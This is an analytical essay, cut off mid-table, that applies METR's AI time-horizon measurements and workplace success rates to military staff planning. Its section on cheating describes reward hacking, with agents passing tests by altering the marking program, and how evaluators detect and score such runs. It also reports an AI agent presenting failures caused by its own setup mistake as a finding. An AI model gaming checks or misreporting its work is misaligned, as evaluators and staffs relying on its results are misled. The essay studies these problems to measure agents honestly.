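METR's human times come from newcomers to the project, and someone who already knew it would probably be faster.

Most military timings come from staff working in their own units. A brigade's plans officer knows which battalion is short of vehicles and how the commander likes to fight, and can draw on the sections' running estimates. For METR's purposes, the comparable person would be a trained planner from another brigade who arrives that morning and gets the division's order, the manuals and the unit's written procedures. That planner would need longer than the brigade's own officers. If the four-hour intelligence assessment took the newcomer twice as long, *t* would be eight hours, and the predicted success rate on the 40-hour curve would fall from 87% to 79%.

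METR also asks people to hurry, whereas Howse and Cross found that staffs tend to use all the time they have. This difference makes the brigade's 23 hours too long as a human baseline, while the previous one makes them too short, and there is no reason to think the two errors cancel out.

Among the staffs with public times, the 14 staff college students are probably the closest match. They had general training and worked from a school scenario with no unit history, but their five hours must still be converted to one person's time, and that conversion is uncertain.

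In a real command post, a staff could give an agent the running estimates, earlier orders and the commander's past guidance. The fair comparison would then be with a human newcomer who got the same files, who would also work faster with them. Anyone who quotes a human time for a staff product should therefore say which documents the worker had at the start.

### Software tasks and automatic marks

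METR's technical tasks are more clearly specified than most work, because each states what the result must do in terms that a program can check. Few division orders can be checked that way, and METR notes that most jobs also involve dealing with other people. In follow-up work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when it scored their work as a whole instead of by algorithm.

A program can check that a mission statement contains the who, what, when, where and why, but the commander could still reject it because the purpose is vague or the task is beyond the brigade's strength. A benchmark scored by such a program would give a longer time horizon than one scored by experienced officers.

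The method also works outside software. METR found similar exponential growth in other domains, with horizons at different levels. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) uses it to estimate 50% and 80% horizons on Project Euler, an online collection of mathematical problems that people usually solve by writing programs. The paper cautions that the results depend on the choice of human baseline, the family of tasks and the mix of attempts available for each model. It treats the logistic curve as a convenient summary that doesn't explain how a model's reasoning breaks down on harder problems. A four-hour horizon on software tasks therefore doesn't imply the same ability as a four-hour horizon on Project Euler.

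By the same reasoning, a staff-planning horizon would need its own tasks and its own timed officers. As a rough estimate, suppose an evaluator wrote 50 planning tasks that take eight hours on average and had four officers attempt each one alone. The attempts would take 50 × 4 × 8 = 1,600 person-hours, or 40 person-weeks, which an army could spare. The scoring would probably be harder to arrange, since experienced officers would have to mark both the agents' runs and the human attempts on every judgment task. With six runs per task, each model would produce 300 products to mark.

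### Errors in the human times

The formula contains human time only as the ratio t/h, so an error that multiplies every task's human time by the same factor multiplies the horizon by that factor too. If METR's human times were all double the true values, the correct figure for the 40-hour horizon would be 20 hours. The slope and the doubling time would not change, because every model's horizon would shrink by the same factor.

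*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through METR's whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, giving Opus 4.5 a range of about 2 hours 20 minutes to 12 hours 15 minutes.

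Leaving out failed attempts also lowers the estimate of human time. In the example of the four workers, the person who gave up after eight hours wasn't counted. Counting those eight hours as a completed attempt would raise the geometric mean from 3.3 to 4.1 hours, which is still too low because the person hadn't finished. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. METR's published figures would then understate what the models can do, at least by this measure.

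METR may have assigned its strongest people to its hardest tasks, but the published data can't show whether it did. If so, their times would be shorter than a typical professional's, and the long tasks would look easier than they are. Correcting for this would lengthen the newest models' horizons most, so true growth would be faster than METR's plot shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

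A sensible minimum allowance for error in any horizon used in the conversion is a factor of about two in either direction, especially for the newest horizon, which rests largely on estimated times. The 40-hour curve predicts 80% success on a seven-hour task. That prediction falls to 68% if the true horizon is 2.3 times shorter and rises to 89% if it is 2.3 times longer.

### The shape of the curve

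METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Fithian and Nguyen relaxed this assumption by replacing the straight line between log time and difficulty with a *spline*, a curve that can bend to fit the data. They used the same spline for all 26 AIs. A more elaborate version also estimates each task's difficulty separately, using methods that exam designers use to measure how hard questions are. The researchers intended both models to improve on METR's estimates and judged them by how well they predicted results that were not used in the fitting.

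Nguyen and Fithian's new horizons predict better than METR's, and differ from them mainly because of the flat stretch of the curve between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon grew from 3 to 30 minutes improved much less than one that went from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both horizons grew tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, which METR reads off the plot and doesn't build into its model. They also find that the time a task takes humans is a good overall guide to how difficult it is for AI, though individual tasks scatter around the curve.

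The flat stretch matters to a staff that wants to cut work into small pieces. METR's formula, with a 40-hour horizon and GPT-5's slope, predicts 97% success on a 30-minute task and 99.7% on a 2-minute one. If difficulty hardly changes in that range, the 2-minute task would also succeed only about 97% of the time. Cutting a five-hour job into half-hour pieces makes each piece much easier for the agent, but cutting those pieces into matrix cells barely raises the success rate on each piece and gives the agent many more chances to make a mistake.

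This also makes the lower rows of the reliability table less certain. For GPT-5, the 25 minutes at 80% and the 9 minutes at 90% both fall on the flat stretch, where a small change in difficulty corresponds to a large change in time. The slope of 0.81 comes from one of these figures, so it is uncertain too. For a model with a 40-hour horizon, only the 99% row falls on the flat stretch.

### Different tasks, different software, and cheating

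The choice of tasks can change a model's measured horizon. When METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, and the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. With the new estimates, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

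The scaffold matters somewhat less. On the same older tasks, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in METR's previous testing software and 78 minutes in its replacement, and METR found the difference in scores statistically significant. Clumsy access to maps or classified files in a military system could reduce an agent's horizon further, because the agent would spend effort on the tools.

How evaluators score cheating can matter more than either. Some agents pass by exploiting the test, which researchers call *reward hacking*. For example, an agent might find the marking program and change what it accepts. METR looks for such runs with keyword searches, AI reviewers and manual checks, and several people decide how to score the flagged runs. The figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how the evaluators scored its cheating runs.

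To illustrate how large the effect can be, suppose an agent passes six of ten runs on eight-hour tasks but cheats in two of those six.

| Treatment of the two cheating runs | Success rate | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as passes | 6 of 10 | 13 h |
| Drop them | 4 of 8 | 8 h |
| Count them as failures | 4 of 10 | 5 h |

These horizons also use GPT-5's slope. The agent's behavior is identical in all three rows, yet the longest horizon is 2.7 times the shortest. Counting the cheating runs as failures gives the best estimate of how often the agent does the job honestly. It may understate what the agent could do if it had no way to cheat, since the agent might have solved some of those tasks properly.

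A staff that used a program to check an agent's work would have the same problem. If the program checked only whether every task in the division's order appeared in the brigade's list, an agent could pass by copying the whole order, and the brigade would still not know which tasks applied to it.

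## AI success rates on real office and research work

Most of the work that people in companies give AI agents is more like a division's order than a benchmark task. Someone types a request, often a vague one, and later decides whether the result is useful. Success rates on this work are closer to what a military staff would see than benchmark scores are, though companies measure them less carefully.

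### Delegated research at OpenAI

The most detailed figures cover jobs that OpenAI's researchers give to coding agents. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, OpenAI grouped these jobs by how long a person would need and estimated the share that agents finished without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

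| Estimated human time | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The human completion times for these jobs are estimates. In an earlier *Research acceleration* report, from September, OpenAI used estimated human time to represent difficulty but didn't say who or what made the estimates. An AI system that OpenAI calls an "agentic classifier" judged whether each job had succeeded. If the same classifier estimated the hours after reading the whole session, it might have overestimated them for jobs that went badly, which would put too many failures in the longer time bands. The November figures use an updated method, so some of these details may have changed.

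The September analysis also left out every job whose outcome was uncertain, and this matters more for staff work. Suppose 40 of 100 jobs have no clear outcome and agents succeed at 46% of the other 60. The success rate for all 100 could then be anywhere from 28% to 68%. At OpenAI the unclear jobs probably include many that depend on judgment, such as whether a research idea was worth pursuing. If a brigade kept the same statistics, they would cover its task lists and movement tables but omit many of its enemy assessments.

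"Without human help" is a demanding standard. OpenAI reported in September that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour jobs in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. If the same was true in March, when 13% of jobs succeeded unaided, more than 26% succeeded with or without help. A staff would care about both success rates. An intelligence officer who gets a usable assessment after correcting a draft once has saved time, but has to be available and notice the mistake.

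Success varied more by type of work than by length. Between August 1 and October 18, according to EconoTimes, agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of jobs that involved writing code for inference and serving, the systems that run a finished model for its users. Part of the gap may arise because four hours of watching a training run consists of the same short check made many times, which by METR's definition is a short task repeated, while four hours of work on a serving system may be one connected problem. The staff equivalent of monitoring is watching fuel reports for departures from the forecast, and an agent could do that for a whole shift without attempting a task longer than a few minutes.

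The doubling from 23% to 46% also partly reflects what people chose to delegate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that stronger models and better choices about delegation could both explain it. Suppose agents' success rates stay at 79% on monitoring jobs and 25% on serving-code jobs. If researchers delegate one monitoring job for every four serving-code jobs, the overall rate is 36%. If they later delegate equal numbers of each, it rises to 52%, even though the agents haven't improved.

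OpenAI's September data suggest that the mix did move in this direction, since agents' output on monitoring and technical help grew notably between January and August. But researchers were also delegating higher-level and longer jobs, which should lower the success rate. Changes in the mix probably can't explain the whole rise. In March the rate for two-to-four-hour jobs was lower than the later rate for serving code, the weaker of the two published types. For the mix alone to explain the rise, researchers would have had to choose jobs very badly in the spring.

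### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI gave AI models the jobs its own employees do and graded the results by the standard it applies to its employees' work. The project grew out of a trial in February, when the researcher Anson Ho tried to have AI agents do his job and they failed every task. In October, Epoch tested six models on 11 tasks, ranging from graphics to short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

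In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded AI output on each task against a rubric, a list of the things good work must do. A score of 100% means that Epoch would be happy to automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the rubric items on average. Like the "equivalence" scores in the staff-college comparison, this is partial credit. Epoch would have rejected every output or sent it back for revision, so the success rate in METR's sense is zero. Hong's November test of six models had the same result, although it included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of general AI capability.

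That zero understates what the models can do, because Epoch had removed a task from the test after Fable 5.1 made an acceptable basic chart on the first try most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that task. If a test drops each task once a model can do it, the results will always show models failing the rest. The removed task is as informative for a military staff as the others, because it shows that agents meet an employer's standard on small, well-specified products.

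GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with too small a text allowance for the models under test, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models. A staff agent making a similar mistake would leave a fuel company out of its logistics estimate and report that the attack isn't feasible. Each sentence in the estimate could follow from the one before, so a reviewer would catch the mistake only by going back to the inputs.

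### The discount from benchmark to workplace

METR's success curve allows a rough comparison between OpenAI's rates and the benchmark. The geometric midpoint is a fair length for each band, which gives 2.8 hours for the shorter one and 5.7 for the longer. In October the odds of success were 46/54 = 0.85 at 2.8 hours and 35/65 = 0.54 at 5.7 hours. Doubling the human time divided the odds by 1.58, which gives a slope of 0.66. The table compares the resulting curve with one that has a 40-hour horizon and GPT-5's slope.

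| Human time | 40-hour benchmark curve | OpenAI's October rates |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 97% | 73% (extrapolated) |
| 2.8 hours | 90% | 46% |
| 5.7 hours | 83% | 35% |
| 40 hours | 50% | 13% (extrapolated) |

On the workplace curve, the 50% horizon is about 2 hours 13 minutes, one eighteenth of the benchmark's 40 hours. The 80% horizon is about 16 minutes, one twenty-seventh of the benchmark's 7.3 hours. The 16-minute figure is much less certain, because it is far below the length of the shortest job in the data and the curve's shape can't be checked with only two points. The 40 hours was measured for GPT-6 Astra, while OpenAI's researchers probably used several models during October.

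The same calculation for March gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes. Over seven months, the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months compared with METR's 3.6 months. The 80% horizon hardly changed.

Naam (2026), a technology writer, finds a similar gap by another method in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He estimates METR horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks. At 80% success, the estimates for matched models are 33 times the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times the horizon inside Google. For the best models available on September 1, the extrapolated horizon is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times the internal figure for OpenAI and 177 times the one for Google. This implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He also finds that OpenAI's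 internal horizon at 80% grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict, which fits the rough calculation above.

The nine-minute figure for Google is only implied by Naam's ratio. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives a general finding that AI has not significantly accelerated the company's AI research from end to end, and that people remain involved although some parts are becoming automated.

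Naam himself lists three objections to these ratios: the index may not be the best measure, Anthropic may simply be far ahead of the other companies, and some workplace tasks may be impossible.

The extrapolation clearly affects the largest numbers. Nobody measured the 26.7-hour figure, which is nearly four times the 7.3 hours that a work-week horizon gives at 80% success. It also describes the best models anywhere, so a lead for Anthropic would inflate the ratio. The matched comparison avoids most of these problems. If Naam used the same internal figure in both comparisons, that figure is 33 times 12 minutes, or 6.6 hours, which is close to 7.3. A gap of around thirty times at 80% success therefore remains despite both objections, at least for OpenAI.

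Impossible tasks could account for a good part of the remaining gap. METR repairs or removes benchmark tasks that turn out to be broken, but nobody does this for a researcher's requests. Some requests call for a result the data can't support, and others are so vague that no stranger could satisfy them. If 15% of OpenAI's delegated jobs were of this kind, the success rates on the rest would be 54% and 41%, and the 80% horizon would be about 33 minutes instead of 16, which would halve the gap. The 15% is invented, but any share of impossible requests would lengthen the estimated horizon, and the effect grows with the reliability required. If a quarter of the requests were impossible, no agent could reach 80% success at any task length.

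People may also delegate work they expect the AI to fail at. According to The Rundown AI, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents running at once, and the median researcher's daily use was worth $2,400 at list prices. At that scale, a researcher can try a task that will probably fail and discard the result with little attention. A plans officer with one order due at 6 a.m. would choose tasks more carefully and should see a higher success rate on a narrower set of tasks.

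Standards of success differ as well. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), agents worked on 18 software issues that had taken the projects' own maintainers an average of 1.3 hours to fix. METR scored the same work with the original authors' automatic tests and with a manual review of the work as a whole. The agents did worse in the manual review, and the difference came from the standard alone. Anthropic instead measures the share of its research and development work that Claude "led," meaning that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. According to The Rundown AI, this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. It isn't a success rate, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%, and it partly relies on Claude's own ratings.

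Some of the discount disappears when evaluators specify the job in writing. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a test in which 18 models worked simulated nine-hour days, with changing responsibilities and organizational rules to follow. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days, not far below the 77% that the 40-hour curve predicts for a nine-hour task. Gemini 4 Carbon completed 55.4%, and 13 models stayed under 20%. A workday is a string of shorter jobs, so the match with the curve could be a coincidence. But in this setting, which is fairly close to a headquarters shift, success rates differed more between models than they do between benchmark and workplace for the best model.

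Despite these objections, Naam seems right that benchmark horizons overstate what agents can be trusted to do at work. But the discount is probably smaller than his ratio of 33 and depends heavily on the kind of work, so his ratio shouldn't be applied to every line of an operation order.

### Which staff products get the discount

Three features recur in the work that agents did badly, and each has a counterpart in staff planning.

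One reason AI fails at tasks is an unclear goal. In Epoch's work, models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work, and they could suggest promising research directions more easily than they could turn one into a runnable experiment. A military staff has the same difficulty turning a broad idea for an attack into a course of action that specifies which battalion crosses first. Fortune (2026) reports that in an MIT study of text-based work, AI was more likely to fail than succeed at jobs that needed several steps, creativity or precision. That study is from the spring and newer models would do better, but an operation order needs all three at once.

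Missing context hurts AI performance much as an unclear goal does. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style, but the model produced a cluttered graph, while an Epoch designer produced a simple one. The designer presumably knew which details readers didn't need, and nobody had written that down. The low success rate for serving code at OpenAI may have a similar cause, since such code has to fit a large existing system whose limits its engineers know from experience. A brigade's officers have the same advantage over a newcomer. Unlike an unclear goal, this problem is fairly easy to fix, because a brigade can put much of what its officers know into running estimates and written procedures.

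The third feature is the lack of a check. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics because a computer can mark the answers. It is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Few staff judgments can be checked quickly, which is one reason to expect AI to lag on them, as METR's judgment tasks also suggest. That reason deserves limited weight, though, because engineers can test serving code and agents still failed at three quarters of it.

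Checking AI work helps only if it is done in time. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI released a batch of AI-produced mathematics on October 6. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts, after a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others. A brigade that finds an error a day after issuing an order, by contrast, has to correct it while its battalions are already moving.

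The table applies these features to some common staff products. The ratings are judgments, made with the step types from the mission analysis list.

| Product | Type of step | Clear goal | Context on paper | Check before use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of specified tasks | Extraction | Yes | Yes | Against the division's order |
| Movement table | Calculation | Yes | Mostly; road conditions may be missing | Recalculation |
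| Available assets and shortfalls | Calculation | Yes | If the running estimates are current | Against unit records |
| Synchronization matrix | Calculation and judgment | Partly | Partly | Finds clashes in timing, not poor choices |
| Enemy assessment | Judgment | Partly | Partly | Another officer's opinion |
| Course of action | Judgment | No | Little | The wargame, if the staff holds one |

The benchmark curve, with the factor-of-two allowance for errors in its human times, is a reasonable starting point for the top three rows. The October rates are a better guide for the bottom two, which look more like the work that OpenAI's researchers delegate. At those rates, the four-hour enemy assessment from the opening example has a 40% chance of success instead of 87%, and the seven-hour chain has 32% instead of 80%. Even these may be too high for judgment work, since the classifier left out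 jobs whose outcome it couldn't determine. The matrix falls in between, and a staff could split it into two jobs, with an agent looking for timing clashes and an officer deciding what goes in the cells.

The judgment rows may not stay at the bottom for long. In interviews for OpenAI's November report, researchers criticized the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop." They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said OpenAI's own coding agent had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training, for the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

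## How step accuracy and task length combine into success for a whole process

The success rates for office work describe single jobs, but a brigade order consists of many jobs that all have to be right. Three common ways to estimate the success of the whole order are to multiply the accuracy of each step, apply a failure rate per hour of work, or use METR's success curve. For the same eight hours of work, the estimates can range from 99% to under 1%, depending on the method and how finely the work is divided.

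### A fixed accuracy per step

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, whatever happened before, and one wrong step ruins the result. It then gets two steps right with probability p × p, and *n* steps with probability p^n. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this formula to find how many steps an agent can complete at a chosen success rate *s*:

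n = ln s / ln p

At 99% accuracy per step, an agent has an 80% chance of completing 22 steps and a 50% chance of completing 69. Halving the error rate to 0.5% doubles both step counts, so small gains in accuracy allow much longer processes.

| Steps | Example | Success at 99% per step | Success at 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Named steps of the MDMP | 93% | 99% |
| 17 | Mission analysis, item by item | 84% | 98% |
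| 50 | Illustration | 61% | 95% |
| 216 | Matrix cells in two-hour blocks | 11% | 81% |
| 500 | Illustration | 0.7% | 61% |

An evaluator who assumes 99% accuracy per step could use this table to show that agents can plan a battle or that they can't, depending on how finely the evaluator divides the process. But 99% can't be the right figure at every level of detail. If each named step contains ten smaller ones and the agent gets each of those right 99% of the time, its accuracy on a named step is 0.99^10, or 90.4%. Seven named steps at 90.4% give the same 49% chance of success as seventy smaller steps at 99%. The formula works as long as the accuracy and the step count come from the same level of detail.

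Accuracy also depends heavily on the kind of step. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to add up the numbers for selected words. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers correctly at least 80% of the time, which implies about 99.99% accuracy per addition. A staff can infer almost nothing from that figure about an agent's accuracy on enemy assessments.

### A constant failure rate per hour

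Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoids counting steps. He assumes that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of work, measured in the time a human would take. Let the failure rate be λ per hour. The agent gets through a very short stretch of Δ hours with probability 1 − λΔ. A task of *T* hours contains T/Δ such stretches, so the agent completes it with probability (1 − λΔ)^(T/Δ), which approaches e^(−λT) as the stretches shrink. If *h* is the length at which success is one half, then λ = ln 2 / h and

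success = 2^(−T/h)

Physicists describe radioactive decay with the same formula, and *h* is the agent's half-life. It is also the agent's 50% time horizon.

The number of equal steps a task is divided into does not affect its calculated chance of success. With *n* steps, each succeeds with probability 2^(−T/(nh)), and multiplying *n* of these gives 2^(−T/h) again. For example, an agent with a 12-hour half-life completes an eight-hour task 63% of the time. It completes a one-hour task 94.4% of the time, so its chance of completing eight in a row is 0.944^8, which is also 63%.

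Under the model, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so the 63% at eight hours becomes 40% at sixteen. The 80% horizon is 32% of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of it. Ord found that this curve fitted METR's early data roughly as well as METR's own curve, although it has one adjustable number instead of two. The match at 80% was only approximate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, which is about 25% of the 50% horizon instead of the predicted 32%.

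For this calculation, *T* has to include all the work that must be right, even the parts that different people do at the same time. The three officers' document in the opening example takes ten hours of work, although its longest chain is only seven hours. The logistics officer's three hours don't delay the document, but a mistake in the fuel estimate can still spoil it. With a 12-hour half-life, the chance of success is therefore 56%, rather than the 67% that seven hours would give. The task-horizon equivalent, the longest coherent piece, is the right measure of the hardest single job, but the reliability of the whole process depends on the total hours of work.

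### Why METR's curve does not chain

METR's curve, fitted to benchmark results, gives the probability of success on a task of length *t* as 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b). The illustrative values used here are a horizon *h* of 12 hours and a slope *b* of 0.58, close to those for Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR gives as 11 hours 59 minutes in a March 2026 research note. The note's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which would make the slope 0.6.

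On this curve, one eight-hour task succeeds 56% of the time. A one-hour task succeeds 81% of the time, so the chance that eight independent one-hour tasks all succeed is only 0.81^8, or 18%. The table shows the results for eight hours of work under each method.

| Division of the work | 99% accuracy per step | 12-hour half-life | METR's curve, multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 8-hour task | 99% | 63% | 56% |
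| Eight 1-hour tasks | 92% | 63% | 18% |
| 480 one-minute tasks | 0.8% | 63% | Under 0.01% |

The 18% figure would be correct for eight unrelated tasks drawn at random from METR's collection, but it is wrong for one eight-hour project because the curve averages over different tasks. The agent can do some one-hour tasks almost every time and others hardly ever, and the parts of one project are likely to resemble one another.

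Suppose that in 70% of projects the agent gets each one-hour part right 97% of the time, and in the other 30% it gets each part right 43% of the time. Its average on one-hour parts is 0.7 × 0.97 + 0.3 × 0.43, or 81%, as on the curve. It completes all eight parts of a project in 0.7 × 0.97^8 + 0.3 × 0.43^8 of cases, or 55%, which is almost exactly the curve's figure for an eight-hour task. The failed parts are concentrated in the 30% of projects that the agent almost never completes.

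METR's results for GPT-5 show this concentration, with a third of tasks always passed, a third always failed and a third mixed. If the agent has a 50% chance on each run of a mixed task, it would pass the same task near its horizon eight times in a row about 33% of the time, compared with 0.4% if every run had an independent 50% chance. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of an AI's runs on a given task had the same result in 83% of cases. They would have expected about 60% if the runs were independent.

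Doing eight parts of one project is different from repeating one task eight times, though. The enemy assessment and the fuel estimate rely on the same map, mission and division order, so misreading any of these could spoil both, but they need different skills. The correlation between failures in a staff product's parts is unknown, but it lies somewhere between full independence and always failing together.

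The gap also depends on the slope. With the 40-hour horizon and slope of 0.81 used in the earlier sections, one eight-hour task succeeds 79% of the time and eight one-hour tasks all succeed 67% of the time. For Opus 4.6, a few failures on very easy tasks account for much of the shallow slope. In METR's note, counting every task under 15 minutes as a success lowered the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 and raised the 80% horizon to just over 2 hours. Those figures imply a slope of about 0.9, which changes the success rate from 56% to 53% for one eight-hour task and from 18% to 37% for eight one-hour tasks.

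### Whether longer work gets riskier

Ord later changed his mind about the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), concludes that an agent's hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next moment given success so far, falls during a task. He relied on Hamilton (2026), who refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve. This generalizes the half-life formula by adding a shape number *k*:

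success = 2^(−(T/h)^k)

When *k* is 1, this is Ord's original model. The failure rate falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. Hamilton found *k* below 1 for every AI he tested, typically around 0.6. For people, it was about 0.37.

For a staff, *k* determines whether dividing the work helps. The table gives the results for a 12-hour horizon, assuming each one-hour piece starts fresh, with no problems carried over from the previous one.

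| Failure rate during a task | One 8-hour task | Eight fresh 1-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Falls (k = 0.6) | 58% | 29% |
| Stays constant (k = 1) | 63% | 63% |
| Rises (k = 2) | 73% | 96% |

Splitting a long task into shorter pieces lowers the chance of success if the agent's failure rate falls as it works, because each new piece puts the agent back in the risky opening phase. If the failure rate rises instead, splitting helps because it removes the hours when failure is most likely.

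However, we can't tell from METR's curve which of these is true. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that any such curve with a slope of 1 or less could come from tasks with constant failure rates that differ from task to task. As tasks get longer, the ones an agent still completes are increasingly those with low failure rates, so the average rate seems to fall even though each task's rate stays constant. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. His half-life model could therefore be right for each task even though METR's curve fits the whole collection.

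Repeated runs can help show whether the failure rate is constant, falling or rising. With a constant rate, passing a one-hour task four times is as hard as passing a four-hour task once, so the horizon for four passes in a row should be a quarter of the ordinary one. With *k* at 0.6, it should be about a tenth. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría in which the four-pass horizon was only about 2.3 times shorter than the ordinary one, which suggests a *k* of about 1.6 and a rising rate.

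Zhao's estimates agree for the five strongest models in METR's older data. The newer data are less clear, because when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, the estimates could not rule out a constant rate for any of the ten strongest models. Another possible explanation for the repeated runs is that long tasks are harder for an AI than their human time suggests, in which case cutting them up would not necessarily help. The half-life model, in which cutting up a task makes no difference, is a reasonable middle assumption until someone tests the same task at several lengths.

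These formulas differ most at high reliability. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the 99% horizon is about 10 minutes under the half-life model and 16 seconds on METR's curve with a slope of 0.58. Ord compares curves fitted to the same data and finds that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of METR's. He concludes that such horizons are deeply uncertain.

### Errors in long runs come in clusters

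Records of individual steps allow a more direct test of independence. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. The software engineering and computer use runs had a right-or-wrong label for every step. The first two rows of the table and the average number of steps come from the paper, and the other figures are calculated from them.

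| | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a wrong step after a right one | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Chance of a wrong step after a wrong one | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Long-run share of wrong steps | 4.8% | 11.2% |
| Average steps per run | 28 | 33 |
| Runs with no error, if steps were independent | 25% | 2% |
| Runs with no error, given the clustering | 43% | 17% |

Steps are not independent, since an error makes another one 11 to 14 times as likely. This makes a perfect run more likely than p^n gives when p is the average accuracy. Later errors in a cluster happen in runs that have already gone wrong, so they raise the average error rate without spoiling any more runs. p should therefore be the accuracy after a correct step (97% for software), not the overall average (95.2%).

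The formula's other assumption, that one error is fatal, is also wrong in these data. After a first mistake, software agents still solved the task 72% of the time, but computer-use agents only 19%. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. Software agents can see from a failing test that something is broken, while computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but got too little feedback to fix them. A staff gets such feedback from a clash in a movement table, but not from a wrong enemy assessment. Adding the agents' recoveries to the error-free runs gives success rates of 84% for software and 32% for computer use. Both are probably too high, because in about 43% of failed runs problems built up without a single decisive mistake.

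Errors cluster partly because models imitate their own mistakes. In another experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave models one word per turn and asked for a running total, then secretly put wrong totals into the record of earlier turns. The more wrong totals the record contained, the worse the models did later, and larger models were no more resistant. Models that reasoned before answering were largely unaffected. The agents Rahman and colleagues studied still made clustered errors, perhaps because an agent that misunderstands its task gets several steps wrong for the same reason.

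Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested whether long tasks fail more often than independent steps would predict. They ran ten models on 396 tasks and treated a long task as four short ones in a row. One weaker model, Qwen3 30B, passed 75.8% of short tasks, so the formula predicts that it would pass 33% of long ones, but it passed 22%. Khanal and colleagues think errors persist from step to step. But for the reason given above, persistence alone can't explain a result below the prediction, so the later parts of long tasks must have been harder for the model than the short tasks.

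The stronger models don't show the shortfall. DeepSeek V3 passed 92.9% of short tasks, which predicts 74% for long ones, but it passed 85%. The prediction treats a long task as four short ones, which is a rough assumption because the short tasks take a person up to 5 minutes and the long ones take 30 to 120.

The same experiment shows that the time a person needs can be a poor guide to an agent's success on document work. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only 4 to 8 tool calls from an agent, while software tasks of the same length need 15 to 25. At 99% accuracy per call, an agent would get all six calls right in a six-call task 94% of the time, and all twenty right in a twenty-call task 82% of the time. From the shortest tasks to the longest, the average score, with partial credit, fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.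 Extracting tasks from a division's order is document work, so a success rate estimated from the hours an officer would need may be too pessimistic.

### What a check is worth

If someone checks each step and catches and repairs a share *c* of the errors, the error rate per step falls from 1 − p to (1 − c)(1 − p). At 99% accuracy, a check that catches 80% of errors cuts the error rate from 1% to 0.2%. A 50-step process then succeeds 90% of the time (0.998^50) instead of 61%, and a 500-step process succeeds 37% of the time instead of 0.7%. In the half-life model, the check multiplies the half-life by 1/(1 − c), so an 80% catch rate raises a 12-hour half-life to 60 hours.

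These gains depend heavily on who corrects a rejected product. If the staff sends it back to the same agent, a second attempt by GPT-5 near its horizon would raise success only from 50% to about 58%. A retry therefore works about one time in six, and the check removes only 0.8 × 1/6, or 13%, of the errors. Retries could work more often on easy steps.

| Treatment of errors | Share of errors removed | Success over 50 steps |
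|---|---|---|
| No check | 0% | 61% |
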